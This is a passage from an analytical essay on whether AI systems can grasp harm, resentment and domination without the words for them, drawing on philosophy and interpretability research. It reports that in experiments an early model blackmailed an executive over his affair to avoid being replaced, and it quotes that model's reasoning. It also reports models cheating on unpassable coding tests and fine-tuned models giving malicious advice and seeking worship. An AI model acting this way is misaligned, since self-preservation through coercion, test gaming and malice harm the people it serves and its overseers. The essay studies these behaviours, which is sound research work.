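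Only the last step uses emotion words. In that step, the researchers fitted a function that predicts, from these comparisons, people's judgements of how strongly players would feel each of 20 emotions, including guilt and envy. The model matched the judgements well, and its inferences about fairness and reputation contributed to the predictions for nearly every emotion. So before it uses any emotion words, the model already has most of the information it needs to distinguish a player whose opponent betrayed her from one who was merely unlucky.

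However, the researchers decided in advance which wishes the model would consider, so it did not discover that people care about fairness. The model was also designed to match observers' predictions, which may differ from what the players felt. And a single round of a game can make a player angry, but it does not show whether the anger will last, as resentment does.

Inverse planning faces a problem like that of the drug trial, because different combinations of aims and beliefs can explain the same act. A man who never calls his sister may dislike her, or he may believe that she doesn't want to hear from him. Further evidence can help, such as what he does when she calls him. But a learner must first assume something about how sensibly people normally pursue their aims, or it could attribute almost any aim to anyone.

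### Power that nobody uses

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in her choices on an arbitrary basis, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master may never be hit or spoken to harshly, but she still depends on him staying kind. Pettit calls interference arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to take account of the other's interests. A tax inspector who must follow the law and answer to a court can take people's money without dominating them.

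A system therefore can't detect domination from a record of actual interference, which would be the same for the two households that differed only in whether anyone could punish a refusal. It can't detect domination from a ranking learned from encounters either.

Better prediction may not help either. Let the master's treatment of the slave depend on two things, his will *w* and the arrangements *s* that surround them both, such as the law, the neighbours and her chances of escape:

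treatment = f(w, s).

If the master's will never changes, the data show f at only one value of w, a kind one, but domination depends on f at other values. To represent domination, a learner has to work out whether anything would stop the master if he turned cruel while the law and everything else that might restrain him stayed the same. The answer can be no even if he is very unlikely to turn cruel.

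The data can still contain evidence of the master's power. A learner with records of many households could see what happened under less kind masters, or after a kind master died and a worse one inherited. It could read the law that lets a master sell his slave. The slave's behaviour may also be evidence. She may laugh at the master's jokes and study his mood before she asks for anything, which a maid who was free to leave would have less reason to do. A learner trying to explain this caution would have to represent a danger that never appears in the log.

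Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a power that its holder will almost certainly never use hardly reduces it. If they are right, a system that could forecast the master's behaviour well would capture most of what matters about the slave's freedom, though it would miss what Pettit means by domination. Pettit's account also needs some limit on which possibilities of interference count. Any three neighbours could probably overpower a fourth if they all wanted to, but it would be strange to conclude that everyone with three neighbours is dominated. A learner has to distinguish the master's power, which the law protects and he can use at once, from power that the neighbours would first have to organise.

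### Can an outsider follow the concept to new cases?

Harm, resentment and domination all involve standards. A harmed person is worse off, a resentful person believes that someone wronged her, and a dominated person is subject to power that nobody properly controls. Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as cruelty does. John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that an outsider might be unable to master such a concept. Suppose a community calls certain acts cruel, and an outsider who sees no point in the community's concerns tries to learn the word by listing the physical and psychological features of those acts. McDowell saw no reason to think that the acts must have anything in common at that level. If they don't, the outsider can't use the list to work out whether the community would call a new act cruel.

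Philosophers call this lack of a common feature shapelessness. It would be a serious problem for a machine that learned only from descriptions and cared about nothing.

Frank Jackson, Pettit and Michael Smith reply to views of this kind in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They point out that descriptive information strongly guides moral judgement. We may think an act wrong because it broke a promise, then right when we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many others died as a result. People also learn moral words from a limited number of examples and apply them to new cases, largely in agreement with one another. Jackson and his colleagues argue that nobody could learn to do this from the examples unless they shared some pattern.

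In a related argument, Jackson and his colleagues hold that a word applies to something because of how that thing is, and conclude that acts which share a moral word must also share something in their nature. Tsu argues in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) that this reasoning is not compelling and that shapelessness may still be true.

The argument from learning is stronger, but it shows only that successful learners have picked up some pattern. The pattern need not have a short description. Beth's theorem allows definitions far too long for anyone to use, and a neural network can store a regularity across millions of weights without anything like a definition. The argument also doesn't show that a different kind of learner would pick up the same pattern from the same examples. Children may generalise from a few cases of cruelty as their parents do because both flinch at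 pain. A learner without that reaction might need far more examples or generalise differently.

The difficulty may also extend beyond values. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that more general factors can explain why evaluative words seem to go beyond any list of descriptive features. "Heavy" is similar, since people learn the word easily even though no single weight makes both a suitcase and a lorry heavy.

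McDowell's visitor can also study the members of the community along with the acts. An atheist anthropologist can learn to predict what believers will call blasphemous by learning what they hold sacred. A language model's training text is full of people's reactions to what others do, including complaints, apologies and court judgments. Studying people in this way may be enough to grasp resentment, because the relevant standards belong to the person who feels it. To understand a woman's resentment of her brother, an observer has to know what she thinks he owed her but doesn't have to agree. To judge whether he really harmed or dominated her, the observer has to apply some standard of its own.

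People's reactions are a poor guide to harm and domination when they have missed something about the situation. In the early 1970s, a learner that copied the prevailing view at Cornell might have attributed Carmita Wood's resignation to personal reasons, as she did on her own form. To recognise that the professor had harmed her, the learner would have had to work out how her life would have gone if he had left her alone. Recognising that he dominated her would have required working out what anyone there could have done to stop him.

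## Do current language models apply these concepts when nobody names them?

Today's language models have read the words "harm", "resentment" and "domination" many times, so experiments on them can't show whether a system could learn the concepts without the words. Such experiments can still test whether a model applies a concept when nobody names it. For example, someone might tell a model a story like Carmita Wood's without using the word "harassment", and the model would need to recognise the harassment to give a useful reply.

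### Stories that never name the emotion

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as two siblings inheriting their grandmother's house. Their instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through the character's actions, speech, thoughts and bodily sensations.

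The researchers then ran the 1,200 stories for each emotion through the model and recorded its internal activity from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should have been clear. They obtained a pattern v for each emotion by the usual subtraction of averages, taking the average over all the emotions away from the average for that one. From each pattern they removed the main ways in which the model's activity varied during emotionally neutral conversations. They could then measure how closely the activity h produced by a new text matched the pattern:

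match = (h · v) / (|h| |v|).

The score is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

To test the patterns, the researchers wrote 12 messages to the model, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In one, the writer has missed their mother's birthday to go to a party. In another, someone is breaking into the writer's flat while the writer's phone runs out of battery. The matching patterns were strongly active just before the model began its reply. The pattern for "loving" was active for all 12 messages, which the researchers connect to the model's tendency to answer kindly. But some messages hinted heavily at the emotion. The writer who missed the birthday feels "terrible", and one whose colleague took credit for their work wants to scream.

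A second test removed such hints by changing only a number. A user reports taking a dose of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" pattern became more active and the "calm" pattern less. In another version, a cheerful user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. The model's early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses, but in later layers the "terrified" pattern was more active for the larger one. Emotional wording can't explain the difference, because both messages used the same cheerful wording.

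Even so, the patterns are still connected to words. The researchers found that the "angry" pattern made the tokens "anger" and "rage" more likely. The model may respond to a situation with no named emotion partly by linking it to a familiar word, as a reader might think "he's jealous" halfway through a chapter. The model also wrote the stories itself, so they reflect its own idea of each emotion. The researchers checked a sample by hand, ten stories for each of 30 emotions.

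Researchers steered the model by adding or subtracting these patterns, and found that the patterns influence what it does. In one test, the model played an email assistant at a company about to replace it, and read messages revealing that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. The researchers then added or subtracted patterns at 5 per cent of the usual size of the model's activity.

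| Pattern | Blackmail when added | Blackmail when subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the study, says that these results come from an early version of the model and that the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

The "desperate" pattern had a similar effect on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers strongly subtracted the pattern and about 70 per cent when they added it. In one example the model's reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so the pattern can change behaviour without adding emotional language to the text.

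Sofroniew and colleagues caution that many other processes contribute to such complex behaviour, and that the patterns may still contain traces of the artificial stories. They also stress that their results don't show that the model feels anything.

### Where "resentful" lies among the emotions

"Resentful" was one of the 171 words, so it had its own stories and its own pattern, but none of the 12 messages was written to evoke it. The closest was the one about the colleague who took the credit, which the researchers wrote to evoke anger. Their sorting of the patterns into ten groups by similarity is more informative. The model named the groups, and the patterns for emotions related to resentment ended up in three of them.

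| Group | Relatives of resentment | Some other members |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile Anger | resentful, indignant, insulted, offended | impatient, skeptical, stubborn |
| Despair and Shame | bitter, envious, humiliated, hurt | lonely, nostalgic, guilty |
| Competitive Pride | spiteful, vengeful, vindictive | greedy, proud, triumphant |

"Resentful" fits with "indignant" and "offended", because all three usually involve a belief that someone has done wrong. But the same group includes "impatient" and "stubborn", which don't require that belief, while "bitter", perhaps the best ordinary word for resentment that has lasted, is in a different group. The sorting may reflect the tone of an emotion more than the beliefs behind it. The patterns differed mainly in how pleasant the emotions are and, to a lesser extent, how intense. The researchers suspect that a simple analysis of the emotion words might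 produce a similar arrangement. The boundaries are also rough, because a method that puts every word in exactly one of ten groups will separate some words with similar meanings.

The patterns for these related words are at least not interchangeable. The researchers compared the model before and after it was trained as an assistant, using neutral questions and emotionally difficult conversations. Of all 171 patterns, "brooding" increased the most and "spiteful" decreased the most, while "resentful" decreased slightly. But these measurements were taken just before the model's reply, where the patterns mainly predict the tone of what it is about to write, so they don't show how well it recognises resentment in someone else.

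Recognising resentment requires keeping track of who feels it. Sofroniew and colleagues found that a language model has one set of internal patterns for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost unrelated set for the other speaker's. Steering the model with the pattern for "the other speaker is angry" made it apologise, and steering it with the pattern for "the other speaker is afraid" made it offer reassurance. The same patterns appeared when the speakers were two unnamed people instead of a user and an assistant.

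Resentment can also outlast a change of subject. The emotion patterns mostly follow whatever is relevant to the next few words, so the researchers looked for one that would track a character's emotion throughout a conversation. They trained a classifier to choose among 15 emotions, and it was right between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of conversation, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most had little emotional content. The model may look back at the earlier passage when an emotion becomes relevant again, rather than store the emotion at every point in the text.

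Another experiment used dialogues in which a character conceals an emotion. In one, an employee passed over for promotion three times calmly tells a colleague that the right person got the job. The patterns from these dialogues responded to remarks such as "I am not angry" where anger would be expected. When the researchers steered the model with them, characters tended to deny what they felt. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the patterns represent the act of hiding an emotion, not the emotion being hidden. Each dialogue began with a description that named the concealed emotion, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could have inferred it without being told.

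None of these experiments tests whether the "resentful" pattern depends on what the other person meant. Researchers could test this as they tested the drug dose, by changing one detail, such as whether the friend who missed the wedding had received his invitation. If he hadn't, the pattern for resentment should weaken more than the one for sadness.

### Bad advice that nobody labelled as bad

The most relevant experiments on harm test what a model learns from examples of bad conduct. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. The trained model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and argued for enslaving humans. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not occur when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational.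 So the flaws alone did not cause the spread, and the apparent reason for writing them mattered.

The effect also appears outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question it wrote a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. They then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 prompts, most of them unrelated to the training. Training on wrong answers led to malicious or unethical replies in every subject, while training on correct answers did not. When a user needed cash quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

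Wang and colleagues produced the same effect in another model, o3-mini, through reinforcement learning. The training gave the model a higher score when its own answer was wrong, without showing it written examples of bad answers. A score conveys much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suggest that the training may draw on a representation the model already has. In a separate experiment, a model trained on insecure code stopped giving misaligned answers after further training on just 200 harmless examples.

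Something must connect bad car advice with robbing a bank, and a general concept of harm would. A model trained on examples of bad car advice could have learned to leave people worse off, and then done so in situations the examples never covered.

### A concept of harm or a kind of character?

Wrong answers in all eight subjects produced similar amounts of misalignment, although wrong advice about medicine usually does more damage than a wrong answer in mathematics. This is only weak evidence against harm being the connection, because Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity to the common method they used to write the answers. A 2025 result by Woodruff is harder to explain in terms of harm. Training a model on purely aesthetic preferences can also cause emergent misalignment, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*,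 even though odd taste harms nobody.

Wang and colleagues propose that the training makes the model answer as a certain kind of character would. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found the features that had become more active after the bad training and used them to steer the model. One, which they called the "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed such answers. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the models trained by reward.

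Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four smaller models that anyone can download. After they trained the models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, 17 to 35 per cent of the models' answers to eight general questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4 per cent after training on good answers. In one model, steering with a single feature raised the rate to 62 per cent. That feature normally responds to attempts to persuade an assistant to be "evil". Only a fifth of the features they selected for testing had such an effect, but features chosen at random almost never did.

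The team then searched a million web pages for text that activated the features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. Training the models on those pages did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. One possible reason is that the answers show an assistant behaving like a villain, rather than just describing how villains behave. Vetter and colleagues can't say whether the format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference.

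Some explanations need neither a concept of harm nor a character. One, from *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow training erodes a model's safety training. But Wang and colleagues found just as much misalignment after training a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and training on good advice did not cause misalignment. Safety training may still have some influence, because in the reinforcement learning experiments the models without it became more misaligned.

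Another proposal, which Vetter and colleagues attribute to Minegishi and others, is that features of the training examples happen to lie close to toxic features in the model's activity, so training strengthens both. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment spread unevenly across questions. The model's activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the spread depends on what the model already associates with each question, which is compatible with all of these explanations.

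The character explanation has the most direct support, from steering, but it doesn't rule out that models also have a concept of harm. To answer a new question as a villain would, a model has to work out what a villain would do, which largely means hurting people. But stereotypes might be enough for this, since villains in stories often rob banks and want to rule the world.

The educational code doesn't show whether the connection is harm or character, because a flaw in a lesson leaves the student no worse off and the teacher means well. A better experiment would train one model on warm, well-meant advice whose mistakes leave people worse off, and another on contemptuous answers that help them. It would suggest harm is the connection if only the first model went on to give harmful advice about other subjects, and character if only the second became malicious.

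### Power that nobody mentions

Vetter and colleagues' results also bear on domination. Most of the features that caused misalignment related to pursuing power and control, and steering with one of them made a model declare that everyone should worship it. Such open claims to power are easy to recognise, but Pettit's kind master has power over his slave without ever mentioning it. No one has shown that any of these features responds to a case like his.

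The blackmail test comes closer, because it resembles the case of the servant who holds his master's compromising letters. The emails reveal that Kyle has begged a colleague to keep his affair secret and that he is in charge of replacing the model, without stating that this gives the model power over him. In one run with the "desperate" pattern added, the model combined these facts in its reasoning and wrote that "Kyle has massive leverage vulnerability through his affair." In another run, it emailed Kyle that it had read "sensitive personal information" and suggested discussing alternatives, an implicit threat he could hardly have missed.

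The model can therefore identify and use a power that nobody has mentioned, without naming it. This is still limited evidence that it has a concept of domination. Blackmail over an affair is a familiar plot, and the researchers designed the scenario to make the opportunity easy to find. They counted how often the model blackmailed Kyle, so the results don't distinguish runs in which it recognised its power and declined to use it from runs in which it missed the opportunity. Exploiting power over someone is also different from recognising that a third person is subject to such power.

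None of these experiments measures how often a model fails to identify coercion or abuse described in neutral words, or how much the wording matters. A direct test could describe a woman who always checks with her husband before seeing her friends. In one version, she has her own income and could leave. In the other, he controls all the money and could put her out of the house, though he has never threatened to. Each version would be written once in gentle language and once in harsh language. A model that relied on tone would miss the husband's power when the second version was worded gently, and would report domination when the first was worded harshly.

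Of the three concepts, resentment has the most direct evidence, because researchers extracted a pattern for it from stories that were not supposed to name it. But they tested only the patterns for related emotions, such as anger, on new situations. The evidence for harm comes from more models and research teams. It shows that training on one kind of bad conduct can affect many others, though it is less clear that harm connects them. The evidence for domination is the weakest, since it depends mainly on villains who want to rule the world and on a blackmail scenario in which the model itself holds the power.

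## Would the machine's concept match the human one, and could it be put into words?

A model could pass every test described so far and still have a concept that differs from the human one in untested cases. For example, it might recognise the husband's unspoken power over his wife but miss the power of a bank that could ruin a small town whenever it liked.

### Why examples leave the concept open

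Nelson Goodman, whose riddle about induction Rey used against Carey, gave the classic example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future time and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one of them is also grue. The two concepts fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that time.

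Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (with green and blue swapped) would have to mention a time to define "green", just as we do to define "grue", which is why "grue" seems artificial to us. Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched because people have used it in many more successful predictions. A learner without human words has no access to that history, so his answer is little help to it.

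Many different concepts can fit the same labelled examples. If ten yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations. A concept can include or exclude each of them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts. Labels for 100 different situations still leave 2⁹²⁴ concepts that fit. A learner can choose among them only if it already favours some kinds of concept over others.

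In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky applies this point to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then use what they learned to reward more advanced machines. Yudkowsky objected that a detector trained on photographs of smiles, frowns and cats might also accept a smiley face the size of a molecule. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine could easily tell one from a human smile. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because noticing that two things differ doesn't settle whether they belong in the same category.

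Testing the detector on more photographs might not reveal the problem, because new examples expose a wrong concept only if they include some that the right concept would classify differently. Yudkowsky retells a story, which he warns may not be true, about a network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified 100 new photographs perfectly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

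A learner that looks for latent variables in unlabelled data has a similar problem. Suppose that households differ in how much power the head of the house has, *p*, and how fond he is of the others, *a*. The two are independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. Now define

u = (p + a) / √2 and v = (p − a) / √2.

These mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so *u* and *v* explain anything as well as *p* and *a* do. A learner could therefore predict everything in its data without a separate variable for power.

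Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). For any set of independent factors, infinitely many mixtures of them fit unlabelled data equally well. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random starting points and training settings mattered more than the choice of method.

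Other evidence can favour one pair of variables. If a new law limits what heads of households may do, *p* falls and *a* stays the same, but *u* and *v* both change. A learner that had seen many such changes, and preferred explanations in which few variables change at once, would have a reason to separate power from fondness, although that preference would not come from the data.

### Why different learners might still agree

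If most learners share such preferences, they may arrive at similar concepts anyway. In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away. The information that does make a difference can be captured in a few summaries, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas. Wentworth expects a wide range of minds to learn roughly the same summaries, including most everyday human concepts.

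In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell give conditions under which two learners must agree. Split the evidence into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Either part alone is enough to work out its value.

The bias of a coin comes close to meeting both conditions if X₁ and X₂ are the two halves of a long series of tosses. Either half reveals the bias almost exactly, and once the bias is known, one half does not help predict the other.

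Suppose two learners make the same predictions about the evidence, but one uses a natural variable A and the other uses a natural variable B. Either part of the evidence, X₁ or X₂, is enough to work out B, so B = f(X₁) = g(X₂). Once A is known, X₁ gives no information about X₂, so f(X₁) gives none about g(X₂). But the two are always equal, so neither can vary once A is known. A therefore determines B, and by the same argument B determines A. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for variables that meet the conditions only approximately.

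Rank among animals could be natural in this sense, because two naturalists who watched different encounters in the same group would probably work out the same order. The share of patients harmed by the drug in the earlier trial could not be natural, because it can't be worked out from the trial's data, however much there is. Domination is less clear, because a law book might show that a master can sell his slave, while the diary of a kind household might never mention it.

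Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues propose something similar for neural networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They argue that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. To test this, they gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether the pictures a vision model represented as most similar had captions that a language model also represented as most similar. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. The overlap was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

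Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues reported stronger agreement between text models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They trained a system to translate one model's representations of texts into another's, without giving it any examples of the same text represented by both models. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, found that some common measures of similarity rise simply because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, the evidence that whole representations converge largely disappeared. Different networks still tended to represent the same items as close neighbours.

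### Would they agree about harm?

Huh and colleagues also found that language models represent the similarities between colours much as people perceive them. But almost any large collection of pictures or text contains information about colours and everyday objects. The boundary of an evaluative concept may depend on what people care about, which a picture of the situation might not show. Yudkowsky calls such categories "unnatural", meaning that their boundaries depend sensitively on human values.

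He gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose severe brain damage led to a long dispute over ending her life support. A machine that had learned from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece would have no basis for deciding whether ending it was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that divided people in her case would never have influenced the labels.

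A language model is in a better position, because its training text includes people's arguments about such cases. Convergence seems more likely for resentment than for harm or domination, because people's reactions are a better guide to resentment. Two models trained on similar web text might agree about what people call harmful and both miss harms that the writers overlooked, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either has the right concept.

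Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect human and machine concepts to move further apart. They argue that machines that surpass people will use concepts people don't have, though they accept that the gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human ability. They also point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer. But they assume from the start that people and machines have different concepts, and a machine could also surpass people by using familiar concepts faster.

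### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, is a useful test because it learned by playing against itself, knowing the rules but never seeing a human game or a human term such as "king safety". In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes to find human chess concepts in its network. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote another 116.

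Probes could recover many of these concepts, at least in part, from the trained network. The probes' accuracy on many of them began to rise quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The researchers also worked out how much each type of piece contributed to AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. After 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to the values beginners learn from books.

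Other parts of AlphaZero's knowledge matched human concepts less well. Probes for Stockfish's measure of threats became more accurate as AlphaZero improved, then less accurate as it improved further. Most of the patterns that an automatic search found in the network's later layers remained unexplained.

Separate training runs with the same design and rules also produced different preferences. In one position from a popular opening, experts consider two replies about equally good. Two of the four runs gave one reply a probability of around 90 per cent, and the other two strongly preferred the alternative. The runs may have learned similar piece values because misjudging those values loses games, whereas choosing either of two good replies does not.

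Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people might not have. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. The researchers took the network's activity at each step of the continuation it preferred, z⁺, and of a worse one, z⁻. They then searched for a pattern v, with as little in it as possible, that matched the better line at least as well at every step:

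v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻.

This produced a large number of patterns, many of which were already familiar, or were useful in only one position. To find out which could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a pattern and tested it on new ones, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the patterns. They then checked whether each remaining pattern could be built more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games, which eliminated a further 27.1 per cent. But this second check covers only recorded human games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that has never come up in one.

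Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
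| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47 per cent afterwards. Their scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king, which would later let it give up its queen for two less valuable pieces. In another puzzle for the same concept, it prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice next to its own king. A grandmaster called that plan "not natural".

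If the grandmasters learned these concepts, they did so from examples alone, without words for them. But they may instead have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think players this experienced are less likely to do so. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped settle this. The researchers also admit that it isn't clear what the two puzzles have in common for AlphaZero.

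### Giving a model a new word

With a language model, researchers can add a word for a concept and then ask the model what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. The method has five steps:

1. Freeze all the model's existing weights.
2. Add a new token, and give it the list of numbers that represents an unrelated word such as "accurate".
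3. Collect answers that illustrate a concept, such as answers of a single sentence, and pair each with a question that ends "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the gap.
4. Adjust only the new token's numbers until the model tends to produce answers of that kind.
5. Ask the model what the new word means, put its description in place of the word, and check whether the description has the same effect.

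The researchers call the last check plug-in evaluation. They score each word or description by how much of the gap it closes between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples:

score = (result − ordinary) / (examples − ordinary).

Across seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, the new words closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap, and longer descriptions closed 83 per cent. When the model suggested a single synonym, its most common suggestion closed 25 per cent and its best closed 39 per cent.

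Gemma suggested an unexpected synonym, "lack", for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma wrote little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request reduced the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a much larger Google model, from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because both models treat it as a request to be brief and people don't.

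Some of the other synonyms may reflect the method more than what the model learned. The new word for short answers started with the numbers for "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". The word for answers that overuse "like" started with the numbers for "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". Asking for a "solitary" answer closed only 2 per cent of the gap. In these cases the synonyms seem to reflect the word's starting point, even though its effect on the model's answers had changed.

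The success of the longer descriptions is also hard to interpret. Gemma answered 12 questions about each new word, and a stronger model summarised its answers. The prompts also told Gemma to give the trained kind of answer, so its replies could display the behaviour as well as describe it. The stronger model might then have based its summary on the behaviour displayed rather than on Gemma's description of it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the overuse of "like".

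All seven concepts already had ordinary English names. The closest to an unnamed concept was "answers that a stronger model would consider more probable". When the researchers asked Gemma for such answers, it succeeded 67 per cent of the time with a new word and 28 per cent with five examples in the prompt. They didn't report a description of this concept that people could use.

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method with a different model, Mistral 7B. A new word for answers suited to young children closed 69 per cent of the gap, but plain instructions closed 86 per cent. When they asked what the word meant, the model sometimes made up words, such as "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand. The researchers think the model was more likely trying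 and failing to write the new token, which it had never had to produce in training, than coining a name for its concept.

### What a model can put into words

A model may also use information that it isn't ready to express. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to find the parts of a model's activity that it could turn into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activity h would affect the final layer at the same point in the text and later. They averaged this over a thousand texts:

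J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Combining J with the model's last step, which turns activity into probabilities for tokens, gives a list of the words that the activity makes more likely, on average, across many contexts. This averaging helps separate the words a model could produce about a concept from those it is producing at the moment.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the part of a concept's pattern made up of these expressible directions accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, but it largely determined what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, then replaced part of its pattern with the corresponding part for a different sport before it answered. Swapping only the expressible part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped only the rest at the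 same strength.

Another experiment shows how a model can use a quantity without having it ready to report. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the expressible words. When asked how long the lines were, it answered "46", and numbers did appear. The researchers then swapped the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. This changed the model's answer to "65" but didn't affect where it broke its lines.

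The method is less informative about concepts that have no word, because it looks for directions linked to tokens. Its basic version can't find concepts whose names take several tokens. A concept unlike any human one might appear as a few loosely related words or not at all. The other 93 per cent or so of the variance could consist of further details about familiar concepts, so it isn't evidence of wordless ones.

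People and machines that can name a concept may still be unable to explain how they use it. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that people often give fictitious accounts of their own thinking. They cite earlier work in which a language model's explanation of how it added numbers had little to do with how it reached the answer.

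### How to detect a mismatch

To test whether a network's concept of domination matches the human one, researchers could first look for cases that its training didn't settle. They could train several copies from different random starting points and collect the new stories that the copies classify differently, much as AlphaZero's training runs favored different opening moves. People would then judge those stories. Because the copies might all make the same mistake, researchers would also need stories designed to separate domination from things that often accompany it, such as rudeness, high rank or lack of affection.

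Researchers could then ask the model to describe its concept and give the description to people who had not seen its judgements. If those people sorted new stories as the model did, the description would have captured the concept well enough for sorting stories. Testing the description only on other models would not be enough. The word "lack" made both Gemma and Gemini give short answers, but few people asked for "a lack answer" would think to give a short one.

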